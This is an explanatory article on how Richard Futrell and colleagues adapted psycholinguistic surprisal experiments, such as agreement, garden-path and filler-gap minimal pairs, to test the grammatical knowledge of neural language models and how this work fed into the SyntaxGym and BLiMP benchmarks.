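# Richard Futrell and the use of psycholinguistic experiments to test language models

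## Surprisal, minimal pairs and the origin of the method

Around 2018 Richard Futrell, Ethan Wilcox, Roger Levy and several colleagues began to test neural language models much as psycholinguists test people. Psycholinguists study experimentally how people produce and understand language, and one of their standard methods is to time volunteers word by word as they read carefully matched sentences. The group gave sentences of this kind to neural networks and, instead of reading times, recorded how improbable each word was under the network's predictions. They wanted to know whether a network that learns only to predict words also keeps track of grammatical structure. For example, a person who has read "As the doctor studied the textbook" knows that a main clause still has to come, and the group asked whether a network's predictions at that point reflect the same requirement.

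Futrell is an associate professor of language science at the University of California, Irvine, whose work combines information theory, computational linguistics and psycholinguistics. Futrell, Wilcox and colleagues (2019) had a practical as well as a scientific reason for testing language models. In *Neural Language Models as Psycholinguistic Subjects*, they pointed out that engineers were building language software on the internal representations of neural networks, but nobody had a firm understanding of what those representations contained, which made the software hard to interpret and control. Tal Linzen and others had been running tests of this general kind since 2016.

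### Surprisal and reading time

A language model is a system that assigns a probability to each possible next word or token (a word or a piece of one), given the preceding text. The surprisal of a word is the negative base-2 logarithm of that probability:

S(x) = −log₂ p(x | context)

Surprisal is measured in bits, and each halving of a word's probability adds one bit. A word with probability 1 has a surprisal of 0 bits. At probability 1/2 the surprisal is 1 bit, at 1/8 it is 3 bits, and at 1/1000 it is just under 10. The probability of a phrase is the product of the probabilities of its words, each in its context, so the surprisal of the phrase is the sum of the surprisals of its words. An experimenter can therefore measure surprisal at a single word or add it up over a whole clause.

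Psycholinguists cannot watch a reader work out the structure of a sentence, so they measure reading times to see where the reader slows down. People read predictable words faster. Smith and Levy (2013), in *The effect of word predictability on reading time is logarithmic*, give the example of "The children went outside to…", which more than nine people in ten continue with "play". The same word makes sense after "My brother came inside to…", but people almost never supply it there, and on average they read it more slowly.

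Hale (2001), in *A Probabilistic Earley Parser as a Psycholinguistic Model*, proposed surprisal as the measure of this difficulty. (The Association for Computational Linguistics gave the paper a Test of Time Award in 2026.) In Hale's model, a reader keeps every grammatical analysis that fits the words so far, each with its own probability. A new word rules out some analyses, and the more total probability those analyses had, the more effort the word takes to process. In "The horse raced past the barn fell", English speakers tend to take "raced" as the main verb until they reach "fell", which leaves only the reading that someone raced the horse past the barn and it fell. Hale wrote a small probabilistic grammar for the sentence and computed each word's surprisal, which was about 5.9 bits for "fell" and no more than 1 bit for any earlier word.

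Levy (2008), in *Expectation-based syntactic comprehension*, reached the same formula from a different starting point. Levy describes a reader in mid-sentence by a probability distribution over all the complete structures T that the sentence might turn out to have. The difficulty of the next word is then the size of the change it forces in that distribution, measured by relative entropy:

D(P_new ‖ P_old) = Σ P_new(T) · log₂ [P_new(T) / P_old(T)]

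The new word w rules out every structure incompatible with it. The remaining structures had a total probability of P_old(w), so each one's probability must be multiplied by 1/P_old(w) for the total to be 1 again. The ratio inside the logarithm is therefore the same for every remaining structure, and the sum reduces to −log₂ P_old(w), the surprisal of w. If a word rules out structures that held three-quarters of the probability, the probability of each remaining structure grows fourfold and the surprisal is 2 bits.

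Levy called surprisal a "causal bottleneck". In surprisal theory, a comprehender's representations affect reading difficulty only through the word probabilities they yield. Two systems with quite different inner workings but identical word probabilities therefore lead to the same predictions about reading. Likewise, an experimenter who records only surprisal cannot distinguish between networks that work differently but assign the same probabilities.

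If Hale and Levy are right, reading time should rise linearly with surprisal, the negative logarithm of a word's probability. Smith and Levy tested this on two large sets of reading data and found that it held for words ranging from nearly certain to one in a million. The review *Prediction in reading* explains that, under a logarithmic effect, a drop in probability from 1 to .5 adds as much reading time as a drop from .1 to .05. On the simplest rival account, readers guess the next word and slow down by a fixed amount when they guess wrong. Reading time would then change linearly with raw probability, and the second drop would add only a tenth as much time as the first.

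The logarithmic form has held up fairly well. Shain, Meister and colleagues (2024), in *Large-scale evidence for logarithmic effects of word predictability on reading time*, found it again in six English datasets with over 2.2 million data points. A 2021 experiment by Brothers and Kuperberg had pointed to a linear relation, but Buggy, Cho and colleagues (2026), in *Predictability Effects in Natural Reading are Logarithmic*, tested the same materials with eye tracking and found a logarithmic one.

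Surprisal does not explain everything that readers do. Timkey, Huang and colleagues (2026), in *Eye movements reveal a dissociation between prediction and structural processing difficulty*, recorded the eye movements of 368 people reading difficult sentences, some of the same type as Hale's, and compared the recordings with 409 sets of surprisal estimates from language models. When readers moved straight on from the critical word, surprisal predicted most of the slowdown. They slowed by 17 milliseconds, and surprisal from GPT-2, a model that OpenAI released in 2019, predicted 12. When readers went back to reread, surprisal greatly underestimated the delay. They took an average of 313 extra milliseconds to get past the critical word, and the largest prediction was 29.

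This is a serious problem for surprisal as a full theory of human reading, but a smaller one for the tests of networks. In *RNNs as psycholinguistic subjects*, Futrell, Wilcox and colleagues (2018) stated that they were not trying to model human processing difficulty directly. They borrowed the logic of the experiments, and a network's surprisal can be calculated directly from its output, without converting it into milliseconds.

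### Why the sentences have to match

Checking whether a language model gives grammatical sentences a higher probability than ungrammatical ones is not a sound test of its grammatical knowledge, because vocabulary, length and plausibility also affect probability. Futrell and Mahowald (2026) show this with two strings in *How linguistics learned to stop worrying and love the language models*. GPT-2 gives the ungrammatical "Snails died the old" a probability of about 2⁻⁴⁹ (a surprisal of 49 bits) and the grammatical "The ancient crustaceans expired" about 2⁻⁵⁵ (55 bits). The ungrammatical string is about 64 times as probable because the grammatical sentence uses rarer words.

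A fixed probability threshold would not help distinguish grammatical sentences from ungrammatical ones either. Marvin and Linzen (2018), in *Targeted Syntactic Evaluation of Language Models*, note that a language has infinitely many grammatical sentences. Because their probabilities cannot sum to more than 1, all but a finite number of them fall below any positive threshold.

Perplexity, the usual score for a language model, has a different weakness. It summarizes how well a model predicts unseen text, and in ordinary text most of what comes next can be predicted from nearby words, so a model can score well even if it handles syntax poorly. Marvin and Linzen cite a comparison by Tran and colleagues in which the model with somewhat better perplexity made three times as many errors on difficult subject–verb agreement.

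The remedy is the minimal pair, which *Controlled Evaluation of Grammatical Knowledge in Mandarin Chinese Language Models* (2021) defines as two sentences that differ in grammaticality or acceptability but otherwise match in structure and wording. The standard example is "The keys to the cabinet are on the table", paired with the same sentence using "is". The experimenter feeds the model "The keys to the cabinet" and compares the probabilities of "are" and "is". Both verbs follow the same context, so differences in the plausibility of the context cannot affect the comparison. The noun next to the verb is singular, so a rule of agreeing with the nearest noun gives the wrong answer. A model that only counts sequences of up to four words cannot solve the problem, because the span from "keys" to the verb is five words long.

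The difference in overall frequency between "is" and "are" can still affect this comparison. Adding the same pair with a singular subject ("The key to the cabinet is/are") controls for this and yields four conditions, a 2 × 2 design. Futrell and Mahowald's results for GPT-2 show why the control is useful. After a plural subject, the correct verb was always more probable, but after a singular subject it was more probable in only 79% of cases. However, "is" was always more probable after a singular subject than after a plural one, even in the cases where "are" was more probable than "is" after the singular subject.

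### Who contributed what

Psychologists had known for decades that people sometimes make a verb agree with a nearby noun instead of its subject. In *Assessing the Ability of LSTMs to Learn Syntax-Sensitive Dependencies*, Linzen, Dupoux and Goldberg (2016) used agreement to test LSTMs (long short-term memory networks), which are neural networks that read a sentence one word at a time and carry an internal state forward. The test sentences came from Wikipedia. A network trained explicitly to predict whether the next verb would be singular or plural made errors in 0.83% of cases, compared with 6.78% for a network trained only to predict words.

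Both figures are less impressive than they look because most sentences are easy. A model given only the nouns still got about 95% right. On the hardest sentences, where several nouns of the opposite number stood between subject and verb, the word-prediction network did worse than chance. Even a much larger model from Google erred 28.5% of the time with one such noun. Linzen and colleagues concluded that word prediction alone was not enough for a network to learn this kind of dependency.

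Less than two years later, *Colorless green recurrent networks dream hierarchically* (Gulordava, Bojanowski and colleagues, 2018) contradicted that conclusion. The team, which included Linzen, trained LSTMs only on word prediction in Italian, English, Hebrew and Russian. To keep the networks from relying on meaning, such as the fact that dogs bark and neighborhoods don't, they also tested sentences in which every content word was replaced by a random one of the same grammatical form, producing strings such as "It stays the shuttle for honesty insurance and finds". In Italian the networks chose the right form in 92.1% of the original sentences and 85.5% of the nonsense ones, not far behind Italian speakers on the same items. Results were weakest in English, at 81.0% and 74.1%, though the English figures were based on only 41 original sentences. The team's best network also outperformed the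 2016 models on the 2016 test, so the earlier failure probably had more to do with the choice and tuning of the network than with word prediction itself.

The title of Marvin and Linzen's August 2018 paper included what became the usual name for the approach, "targeted syntactic evaluation". The approach tests a model's grammatical behavior with sentences built to isolate one phenomenon. Difficult sentences are rare in real text and hard to control, so Marvin and Linzen generated about 350,000 sentence pairs from templates. The pairs covered agreement, reflexive pronouns such as "himself", and words like "ever" that need a negation earlier in the sentence. For example, "No students have ever lived here" is grammatical and "Most students have ever lived here" is not. These sentences differ at the first word, but the error only appears at "ever". Comparing two candidate words at one position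 would miss this, so they compared the probabilities of whole sentences. Their LSTM scored 94% on the simplest agreement pairs, but it did poorly on many of the harder constructions and performed well below the people who judged the same sentences online.

Futrell, Wilcox, Takashi Morita and Levy posted their preprint in September 2018. Futrell and colleagues, now including Peng Qian and Miguel Ballesteros, published the later paper at NAACL, a computational linguistics conference, in June 2019. The agreement studies had tested whether one word licenses the form of another. In the 2019 paper, the group tested four networks for syntactic state, meaning what a reader or model must keep track of mid-sentence, such as being inside a subordinate clause. They found at least basic evidence of it in all four.

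Part of that evidence came from garden path sentences, in which one word rules out the likely first reading, as "fell" does in Hale's example. Marten van Schijndel and Linzen had already demonstrated garden path effects in a recurrent network, using sentences that stayed ambiguous for two words. Futrell's group tested a type of ambiguity that nobody had yet tried on such networks, in sentences that stayed ambiguous for longer.

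They also borrowed other methods from psycholinguistics. Their items came in factorial sets, typically four versions of a sentence that cross two factors. They analyzed the surprisals with mixed-effects regression, a statistical method that separates the effect of those factors from chance differences between items, such as one item containing rarer words than another. They registered the experiments and analyses for the 2018 preprint in advance. In another 2018 paper, Wilcox, Levy, Morita and Futrell had already used a similar factorial comparison to study filler–gap dependencies, the link between a word such as "what" and the later empty position where a reader understands it.

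*Finding Structure in Language Models* (2024) cites Futrell's group and a 2020 paper by Ettinger for treating models as experimental participants. It cites Linzen, Marvin and several others for comparing minimal pairs, a method that benchmarks such as SyntaxGym and BLiMP build on.

### Two senses of "probing"

The word "probe" has two senses in this literature. Futrell and colleagues probe what a network has learned with a behavioral test, in which they give it sentences and compare the probabilities it produces. Other researchers train a small second model, called a probing classifier, to read a linguistic property from the network's internal activations. *Visualisation and 'diagnostic classifiers' reveal how recurrent and recursive neural networks process hierarchical structure* (2017) presented an early form of this technique.

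*The emergence of number and syntax units in LSTM language models* (2019) uses "probe" both for a set of controlled agreement sentences and for a test of whether the network's activations predict how many phrases are still open at each word. Futrell and Mahowald reserve "probing" for work on internal states and call the minimal-pair tests behavioral comparisons.

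## Designing a surprisal test and reading its result

A surprisal test starts with a grammatical rule. The experimenter predicts where a network that follows the rule should assign higher surprisal in one version of a sentence than in another, then writes sets of sentences that differ only in the relevant respects, chooses which words to measure, and checks whether the predicted difference holds across many sets. Futrell and colleagues' test of subordinate clauses is a simple example of this procedure.

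### The subordinate-clause test

A network that has learned that a clause with "as" needs a main clause has to keep track of this requirement from the first word of the sentence to the comma. If it does, a main clause that follows the "as" clause should have lower surprisal than it would without "as", and a full stop there should have higher surprisal.

To test both, the group varied whether a sentence had "as" and whether it had a second clause, which gives four versions of each sentence. The surprisals below are invented to show the arithmetic.

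| Version | Sentence | Surprisal of target region (invented) |
|---|---|---|
| A | As the doctor studied the textbook, the nurse walked into the office. | 40 bits |
| B | As the doctor studied the textbook. | 9 bits |
| C | The doctor studied the textbook, the nurse walked into the office. | 46 bits |
| D | The doctor studied the textbook. | 4 bits |

B is ungrammatical, and C is odd because only a comma joins its two main clauses. The target region is everything after the first clause, so it contains a whole second clause in A and C but only the full stop in B and D.

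Licensing effect = S(A) − S(C) = 40 − 46 = −6 bits

Penalty = S(B) − S(D) = 9 − 4 = 5 bits

Interaction = penalty − licensing effect = 5 − (−6) = 11 bits

A negative licensing effect means that "as" makes a main clause more probable, here by a factor of 2⁶, or 64. A positive penalty means that "as" makes an early full stop less probable, here by a factor of 32.

Comparing A directly with B would be misleading, because the ungrammatical B has 31 bits less surprisal just from being shorter. The licensing effect and the penalty avoid this problem by comparing the same words in two contexts. The interaction also cancels any effect that "as" has equally on both continuations. If starting a sentence with "as" added 2 bits to whatever came next, for reasons unrelated to the rule, the licensing effect would shrink to −4 and the penalty would grow to 7, but the interaction would still be 11.

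The group wrote 23 sets on this pattern. A network gives the same surprisal every time it reads the same sentence, so the uncertainty comes from the choice of sentences: another 23 sets would have produced somewhat different averages. Mixed-effects regression allows for this. In a simplified form, the equation for set i is:

surprisal = β₀ + β₁·as + β₂·stop + β₃·(as × stop) + uᵢ + error

The variable "as" equals +½ if the sentence begins with "as" and −½ if not, and "stop" equals +½ if the sentence ends after the first clause and −½ if it continues. uᵢ accounts for differences in overall surprisal between sets. With this coding, β₃ is the interaction, and the significance test checks whether it differs reliably from zero.

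### Which networks passed

The group tested three LSTMs and a recurrent neural network grammar (RNNG), which builds an explicit syntactic analysis as it assigns probabilities to words. JRNN, an LSTM from Google, was trained on about 800 million tokens of news text. GRNN, the English LSTM of Gulordava and colleagues, was trained on about 90 million tokens of Wikipedia. The other two networks used the Penn Treebank, which has only about 1 million tokens of text, labeled with syntactic structure. TinyLSTM was trained on the text alone, and the RNNG on the text with its labels.

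All four models showed the licensing effect, though it was smallest in TinyLSTM. Only GRNN and the RNNG showed the penalty. For JRNN and TinyLSTM, "as" did not significantly change the surprisal of the early full stop (p = .9 and p = .5). These two models had learned that a main clause can follow an "as" clause, but showed no sign of having learned that one is required.

Futrell and colleagues concluded that a network needs either a lot of text or explicit syntactic structure to learn the full requirement. The contrast between the RNNG and TinyLSTM, which were trained on the same text, supports the claim about structure. The claim about quantity is less certain, because JRNN was trained on almost nine times as much text as GRNN and still failed.

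JRNN's result also shows that a significant interaction does not establish that both effects are present. In the 2018 preprint, Futrell and colleagues described a weaker penalty in both JRNN and GRNN, but the significance test they reported was for the interaction, which was significant for both networks. A licensing effect of −11 bits with no penalty gives the same interaction as the −6 and 5 in the example. The problem became visible only when the 2019 paper tested the licensing effect and the penalty separately.

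The group then lengthened the subordinate clause by attaching phrases or relative clauses to "the doctor" and "the textbook". In GRNN the interaction weakened steadily as the added material became longer and more complex, so the network's representation of the requirement seemed to gradually weaken. The other networks showed no such clear pattern.

### Garden path tests

A garden path test compares an ambiguous sentence with an unambiguous version. In "When the dog scratched the vet with his new assistant took off the muzzle", the dog at first seems to have scratched the vet. The words "took off" rule this out, because "the vet" must be their subject. A comma after "scratched" prevents the misreading, so the garden path effect is the surprisal of "took off" without the comma minus its surprisal with the comma.

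The second factor was the verb. "Struggled" cannot take an object such as "the vet", so a reader who uses this fact should not be misled after "When the dog struggled", even without a comma. The group wrote 32 sets, and all four networks showed the basic effect, but only JRNN and GRNN showed a significantly smaller effect after verbs like "struggled". This is a demanding standard, since psycholinguists have disagreed about whether people use this information as they read.

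Another 29 sets used sentences like "The woman brought the sandwich from the kitchen tripped on the carpet". Here "brought" looks like the main verb until "tripped" shows that somebody brought the woman the sandwich. Adding "who was" before "brought" removes the ambiguity, and the difference in surprisal at "tripped" between the two versions is the garden path effect. Replacing "brought" with "given" should also remove the ambiguity, because "given" cannot be a main verb on its own.

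The table gives each average effect with its probability ratio (2ᵏ for k bits), along with the finer tests.

| Network | Training tokens | Penalty for a missing main clause | Smaller effect after "struggled" | Effect at "tripped" | Probability ratio | Smaller effect with "given" |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| TinyLSTM | about 1 million | no | no | 0.3 bits | 1.2 | no |
| RNNG | about 1 million, with syntax | yes | no | 2.8 bits | 7.0 | yes |
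| GRNN | about 90 million | yes | yes | 3.6 bits | 12.1 | yes |
| JRNN | about 800 million | no | yes | 1.9 bits | 3.7 | yes |

All four effects at "tripped" were statistically significant, including TinyLSTM's. But in TinyLSTM the misleading version made "tripped" only about 1.2 times less probable, compared with 12 times in GRNN, so significance alone is a poor measure of how much a network has learned.

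In three networks, "given" reduced the effect, but "tripped" was still significantly more surprising after "The woman given the sandwich" than after "The woman who was given the sandwich". Futrell and colleagues inferred that these networks treated "given" as only a noisy cue to a relative clause. The networks may instead predict less well after any rare construction, and this comparison cannot distinguish between the two explanations.

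These networks are small and old by current standards. The results show what LSTMs of 2018 and 2019 could learn from predicting words and do not describe present models.

### Reflexives and negative polarity items

The 2018 preprint also reported clear failures, which a simpler design would have missed. One test used 30 professions with a strong gender stereotype. JRNN assigned lower surprisal to "himself" than to "herself" after "The lumberjack cut", which on its own looks like knowledge of how reflexive pronouns work. (GRNN showed no reliable effect of the stereotypes, so the group did not test it further.)

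The group then added a second profession that the pronoun cannot refer to, as in "The lumberjack who is related to the hairdresser cut herself". Only the lumberjack's gender should affect surprisal at the pronoun. Yet when the lumberjack did not match the pronoun, a matching hairdresser lowered surprisal by as much as a matching lumberjack would have. JRNN had apparently learned to expect a pronoun that matches some earlier noun, regardless of that noun's position in the sentence.

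Negative polarity items, such as "ever" and "any", gave a similar result. "No bill that the senator likes has ever found support" is grammatical, but "The bill that no senator likes has ever found support" is not, because "no" is inside the relative clause. In 26 sets, the misplaced "no" significantly lowered the surprisal of "ever" and "any" in both JRNN and GRNN. People make a weaker version of this mistake, showing less disruption at "ever" when the sentence contains a misplaced "no". A Japanese LSTM that the group trained made a similar error with "shika" ("only"), which needs a negative verb in its own clause. The network learned to predict a negative verb but often predicted it in the wrong clause.

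### Differences from human readers

Networks can also show the same effect as people but differ in what makes it larger or smaller. When people spend longer on the wrong reading of a sentence, the garden path effect grows, which psycholinguists call a digging-in effect. The 2019 paper tested this with 32 sets of sentences. In "As the author wrote the book describing Babylon in ancient times grew", the ambiguity lasts from "the book" to "grew". In "As the author studying Babylon in ancient times wrote the book grew", which is equally long, it lasts only two words. The longer ambiguity significantly reduced the effect in GRNN and TinyLSTM, the opposite of the human pattern. It made no significant difference in JRNN or the RNNG.

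The size of the effect differs too. To compare sizes, researchers must convert surprisal, measured in bits, into milliseconds of reading time. *Why are language models less surprised than humans?* (2026) describes a standard way to do this, using a 2024 study by Huang and colleagues in which people read garden path sentences mixed with ordinary ones. A regression on the ordinary sentences estimates how much reading time rises with surprisal, after accounting for each word's length, frequency and position. The researchers then apply that rate to the garden path sentences. If surprisal accounts for all reading difficulty, the same rate should work for both kinds of sentence.

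The slowdowns that surprisal predicts are far too small, as Timkey and colleagues also found for readers who went back to reread. *Syntactic Surprisal From Neural Models Predicts, But Underestimates, Human Processing Difficulty* (2022) added a second measure, of how unexpected a word is syntactically. The predicted slowdowns typically grew but were still far smaller than those in human reading times. *A Quantum-Inspired Analysis of Human Disambiguation Processes* (2024) lists several possible explanations, including that people have to go back and reanalyze the sentence, which surprisal doesn't account for.

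The language models' probabilities could instead be the problem. *An Existence Proof for Neural Language Models That Can Explain Garden-Path Effects* (2026) presents fine-tuned (further trained) models whose surprisals can explain the human effects. Such a result would mean that surprisal theory is not ruled out, but it would not show that people's expectations resemble the fine-tuned models' probabilities.

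### Choosing the contrast: filler–gap dependencies

The choice of contrast matters most in research on filler–gap dependencies, where two groups using much the same arithmetic reached opposite conclusions. In "I know what the lion devoured at sunrise", "what" is the filler and the gap is the missing object after "devoured". Replacing "what" with "that" makes the sentence ungrammatical. If the object is present ("devoured a gazelle"), "that" is grammatical and "what" is not.

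Wilcox, Levy and colleagues (2018), in *What do RNN Language Models Learn about Filler-Gap Dependencies?*, combined the four versions into one interaction:

[S(what, object) − S(that, object)] − [S(what, gap) − S(that, gap)]

A positive interaction means the network links fillers with gaps. JRNN and GRNN both had positive interactions, whether the gap was the subject, the object or the object of a preposition. A baseline model that uses only sequences of five words had an interaction of exactly zero. The interaction is typically about 4 bits for simple object gaps, according to *What Syntactic Structures block Dependencies in RNN Language Models?* (2019).

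As with subordinate clauses, a single number can hide which half a network has learned. For this reason Wilcox, Levy and Futrell reported the two differences separately in *Hierarchical Representation in Neural Language Models* (2019). They did so again in a longer study that the journal *Linguistic Inquiry* later published. There, Wilcox, Futrell and Levy (2021), in *Using Computational Models to Test Syntactic Learnability*, also explained why they compare the same word in two contexts. A word such as "yesterday" can follow "devoured" only if there is a gap, so its probability is roughly a product:

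P(yesterday | what) ≈ P(gap | what) × P(yesterday | gap)

P(yesterday | that) ≈ P(gap | that) × P(yesterday | gap)

Dividing the first line by the second cancels the last factor, which contains the general frequency of "yesterday". The remaining ratio gives how many times more probable a gap is after "what" than after "that", and its logarithm is the difference in surprisal.

The study mainly examined islands, structures containing gaps that a filler such as "who" cannot be linked to from outside. "I know who Alex said whether your friend insulted yesterday" is ungrammatical because the gap is inside a "whether" clause. If a network has learned this constraint, "who" should barely raise the probability of a gap there. The researchers tested seven kinds of island on JRNN, GRNN, GPT-2 and GPT-3, and the filler's effect fell significantly in 24 of the 28 tests. To check that complex sentences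 don't block all information, they also measured whether "actress" still raised the probability of "her" inside the same structures, and it did. However, a significant fall in the filler's effect does not show that islands block it completely, which would require a fall to zero.

Wilcox and colleagues used these results against the argument from the poverty of the stimulus, which holds that children learn rules their input does not support and so must have some innate knowledge of language. Islands are a classic example of such rules. The researchers estimated that GRNN was trained on about as many words as an eight-year-old has heard, and it has no obvious built-in bias toward human grammar. They argued that if it can learn most islands from text, the difficulty of learning islands is not evidence for innate knowledge.

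Lan, Chemla and Katzir (2024), in *Large Language Models and the Argument from the Poverty of the Stimulus*, replied that the tests were too easy. They chose two constructions in which a second gap makes a gap inside an island grammatical: parasitic gaps, as in "I know who John's talking to is going to annoy soon", and across-the-board movement, as in "I know who John met recently and is going to annoy soon". Adding "you" after "annoy" fills the second gap and makes either sentence ungrammatical.

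They first tested whether a network prefers the grammatical continuation, which here means that "soon" has lower surprisal than "you" after "annoy". They considered this test lenient, since even the smallest preference counts as success. Across 8,064 sets of parasitic gap sentences, GPT-3 passed 40.9% of the time, and none of the other six models exceeded 18.1%. On across-the-board movement, GPT-3 reached 71.6% and the next best model 30.1%.

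Word frequency can distort a direct preference, as it can with "is" and "are" in the agreement tests. Lan and colleagues acknowledged that the network might prefer "you" because it is so common. Suppose, with invented numbers, that after "who" the surprisal is 5 bits for "you" and 8 for "soon", and after "that" it is 3 for "you" and 11 for "soon". The network prefers "you" in both cases and fails the direct test. But its preference for "you" drops from 8 bits to 3 when there is a filler, so it has linked the filler to the gap.

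Lan and colleagues therefore also counted how often the filler shifted the preference in the right direction. This shift is a difference-in-differences, algebraically the same as the 2018 interaction, but the scoring differs. Wilcox and colleagues tested the average size of the effects, partly because counting sets would score a negligible difference as a success. Lan and colleagues counted sets, which shows how often a model gets the direction wrong. By this measure GPT-2 succeeded on 68.8% of the parasitic gap sets, compared with 5.6% on the direct test. Only GPT-3 and GPT-j, another large model, scored convincingly high, and both were trained on far more text than any child hears.

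To test whether the training text caused the poor results, they retrained a Wikipedia model with 200 extra sentences for each construction. Its difference-in-differences score rose from 14.4% to 65.5% on parasitic gaps and from 56.7% to 97.2% on across-the-board movement. They tentatively concluded that ordinary text contains too little evidence for these constructions. However, the direct score for parasitic gaps rose only from 1.3% to 5.3%, and they trained the model only once on the enriched text.

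The scores also depend heavily on the test sentences. In an earlier draft, Lan, Chemla and Katzir (2022) used different parasitic gap sentences, and all four models they tested, including GRNN and GPT-2, scored between 69% and 98% on difference-in-differences. Pistotti, Brown and Witbrock (2025), in *Evaluating The Impact of Stimulus Quality in Investigations of LLM Language Performance*, criticized the later sentences on similar grounds. For example, "John's talking to" can also mean "John is talking to". Removing the sentences with this ambiguity raised GPT-2's direct score only from 5.6% to 7.0%. On new sentences such as "I know who the story about is likely to amuse soon", GPT-2 scored 60% on the direct test and 80% on difference-in-differences.

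There were only ten new sets, and the 60% was not statistically significant. The new sentences also always used a name such as "Anna" where many of the old ones had "you", so part of the improvement may come from removing a very common word. That would support using the interaction to test whether a network links fillers with gaps at all, but it would not answer Lan and colleagues' larger point, that a network trained on as much text as a child gets should handle these constructions reliably if that text is enough to learn them from. In *Grammaticality Judgments in Humans and Language Models* (2025), all the large language models mostly penalized parasitic gap sentences in which a pronoun fills the gap that the other gap depends on, but their success is weak evidence of what a child could learn from far less text.

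## Turning experiments into benchmarks

By 2019 researchers had tested networks on agreement, garden paths, islands and more. But each study used its own sentences, networks and measure of success, so the results were hard to compare. Two groups then built benchmarks, shared collections of tests that score every model in the same way. Hu, Gauthier and colleagues (2020) assembled 34 test suites in *A Systematic Assessment of Syntactic Generalization in Neural Language Models*. Each suite is a set of items built on one design, with stated predictions about which surprisals should be higher. Warstadt, Parrish and colleagues (2019) generated 67 sets of 1,000 minimal pairs each for *BLiMP*.

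Both benchmarks simplify the results to a shared score, the percentage of items a model passes. Futrell's group had instead estimated the average size of an effect.

### Two scoring rules

Hu and colleagues compare surprisals at target regions, usually across four versions of a sentence. In their subordinate-clause suites, a model passes an item only if a word like "as" makes a second clause more probable and an early full stop less probable. The invented surprisals from the earlier example would pass because adding "as" lowered the second clause's surprisal from 46 bits to 40 and raised the full stop's from 4 to 9. If the full stop's surprisal had stayed at 4, the model would have failed the item, however far the second clause's fell. Requiring both effects prevents a large one from hiding the absence of the other, as happened in JRNN's interaction.

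A model that guesses at random has a 50% chance of getting each of the two comparisons right, so it passes 25% of the time. The garden path suites add a third comparison, which lowers the chance of passing, and a few suites have only one, which raises it. The average chance of passing across all suites is about 25%.

BLiMP compares the total probabilities of two whole sentences, so random guessing would score 50%. Warstadt and colleagues point out a weakness of this rule, using the pair "The cats are numerous" and "The cats is numerous". The surprisals below are invented.

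| Word | With "are" | With "is" |
|---|---|---|
| Verb | 4 bits | 3 bits |
| "numerous" | 10 bits | 16 bits |
| Total after "The cats" | 14 bits | 19 bits |

The model passes because the grammatical sentence has the lower total surprisal, even though the model gave the wrong verb a higher probability. A comparison at the verb alone would count this as a failure. On the parts of BLiMP that allow both methods, Warstadt and colleagues found similar averages, although some individual results changed considerably. They kept whole-sentence scoring because it also works for pairs where no single word reveals the grammatical error.

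Hu and colleagues' suites typically contain 20 to 30 items each, whereas BLiMP's pairs come from templates written by linguists and filled from a vocabulary of over 3,000 words. This gives BLiMP far more variety but also occasional odd sentences, such as "Sam ran around some glaciers". To check the pairs, 20 people judged five from each set. The majority chose the intended answer for 96.4% of them, and individuals chose it 88.6% of the time.

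Some questions need more than a pair of sentences. The LSTM of Gulordava and colleagues scored 46.6% on BLiMP's island pairs, slightly below chance, although Wilcox, Futrell and Levy found that the same network had learned most of the islands they tested. Warstadt and colleagues acknowledge that a choice between two sentences cannot support strong conclusions about islands, and they recommend a factorial design like the one Wilcox's group used.

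### Where the benchmarks came from

Futrell was not an author of either benchmark, but ten of the 2020 assessment's suites, on subordinate clauses and garden paths, come from his group's 2018 preprint. Levy and Wilcox wrote the assessment with three others. Marvin and Linzen's study supplied the agreement, reflexive and negative polarity suites. The collection is usually known as SyntaxGym, after an online platform that the same five people released in 2020. CausalGym later reused its items to study causal interventions inside models.

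BLiMP draws less on the work of Futrell's group. Warstadt and colleagues cite the 2018 preprint as one of several earlier tests of agreement, reflexives and negative polarity items, but they took whole-sentence scoring from Marvin and Linzen.

They also drew on a tradition in linguistics whose main evidence is people's judgments of whether sentences are acceptable. Warstadt had already helped build CoLA, a collection of about 10,000 example sentences from linguistics papers and books. Testing a model on CoLA requires first training a classifier on labeled examples, which makes it hard to tell what the model had already learned. Comparing probabilities within pairs of sentences avoids this problem because it requires no such training.

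### Perplexity and syntactic score

Hu and colleagues used their suites to test whether a model that predicts text better also handles syntax better. They trained four kinds of neural network on 1, 5, 14 and 42 million tokens of news text: a standard LSTM, an LSTM variant designed to favor hierarchical structure, an RNNG and a network with GPT-2's design. Their baseline was a 5-gram model, which predicts each word from the previous four.

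Perplexity was a poor guide to syntactic score. At every corpus size, the RNNG had worse perplexity than the LSTM (69.6 against 57.1 on the largest corpus; lower is better), but its average syntactic score was clearly higher. The type of network also affected the score more than the amount of text did.

Models with GPT-2's design that were trained on 14 million tokens scored about as well on syntactic tests as the original GPT-2, which was trained on over a hundred times as much text. However, the models trained on less text used word pieces that OpenAI had derived from the larger corpus. When Hu and colleagues trained them on whole words instead, their scores fell sharply.

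Warstadt and colleagues, by contrast, concluded that the amount of training text mattered most. On BLiMP, GPT-2 scored 81.5%, compared with about 70% for two models trained on roughly a hundredth as much text. Both conclusions can be right, since Hu and colleagues' controlled comparison stopped at 42 million tokens and GPT-2 was trained on billions. GPT-2's advantage on BLiMP is also weaker evidence than a controlled comparison, because the models differed in design as well as in training text.

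These results are now out of date. Chen and Jumelet (2026), in *Assessing the Impact of Language Disparity on Multilingual Linguistic Ability*, tested recent models from six families on agreement, including base models, which are trained to predict text but not to follow instructions. In the seven languages with the most web text, including English, the largest base model in each family chose the grammatical sentence about 98% of the time on average.

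### How a score can mislead

A 5-gram model scored only 61.2% on BLiMP, and Warstadt and colleagues inferred that a model probably could not solve the benchmark using short word sequences alone. But that score is an average, and there are large differences between sets. In *Evaluating Neural Language Models as Cognitive Models of Language Acquisition* (2023), Vázquez Martínez, Heuser and colleagues note that in four of BLiMP's six subject–verb agreement sets, the verb comes right after its subject. In the other two, another noun comes between them, but the subject is always the first noun, so a model can solve all six sets by making the verb agree with the first noun.

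The researchers trained two 5-gram models on speech to children, one on words and the other on parts of speech. On about a third of BLiMP's sets, at least one of the two beat BabyBERTa, a small neural network trained on the same speech. They also wrote a simple rule for each set that ignored sentence structure, such as choosing the sentence that contains a certain word. The rules averaged 84.35%, higher than GPT-2's score. The researchers knew the right answers when they wrote the rules, and there is no evidence that neural networks use similar ones. Even so, an overall score of 84% on BLiMP is not enough to establish that a model uses sentence structure.

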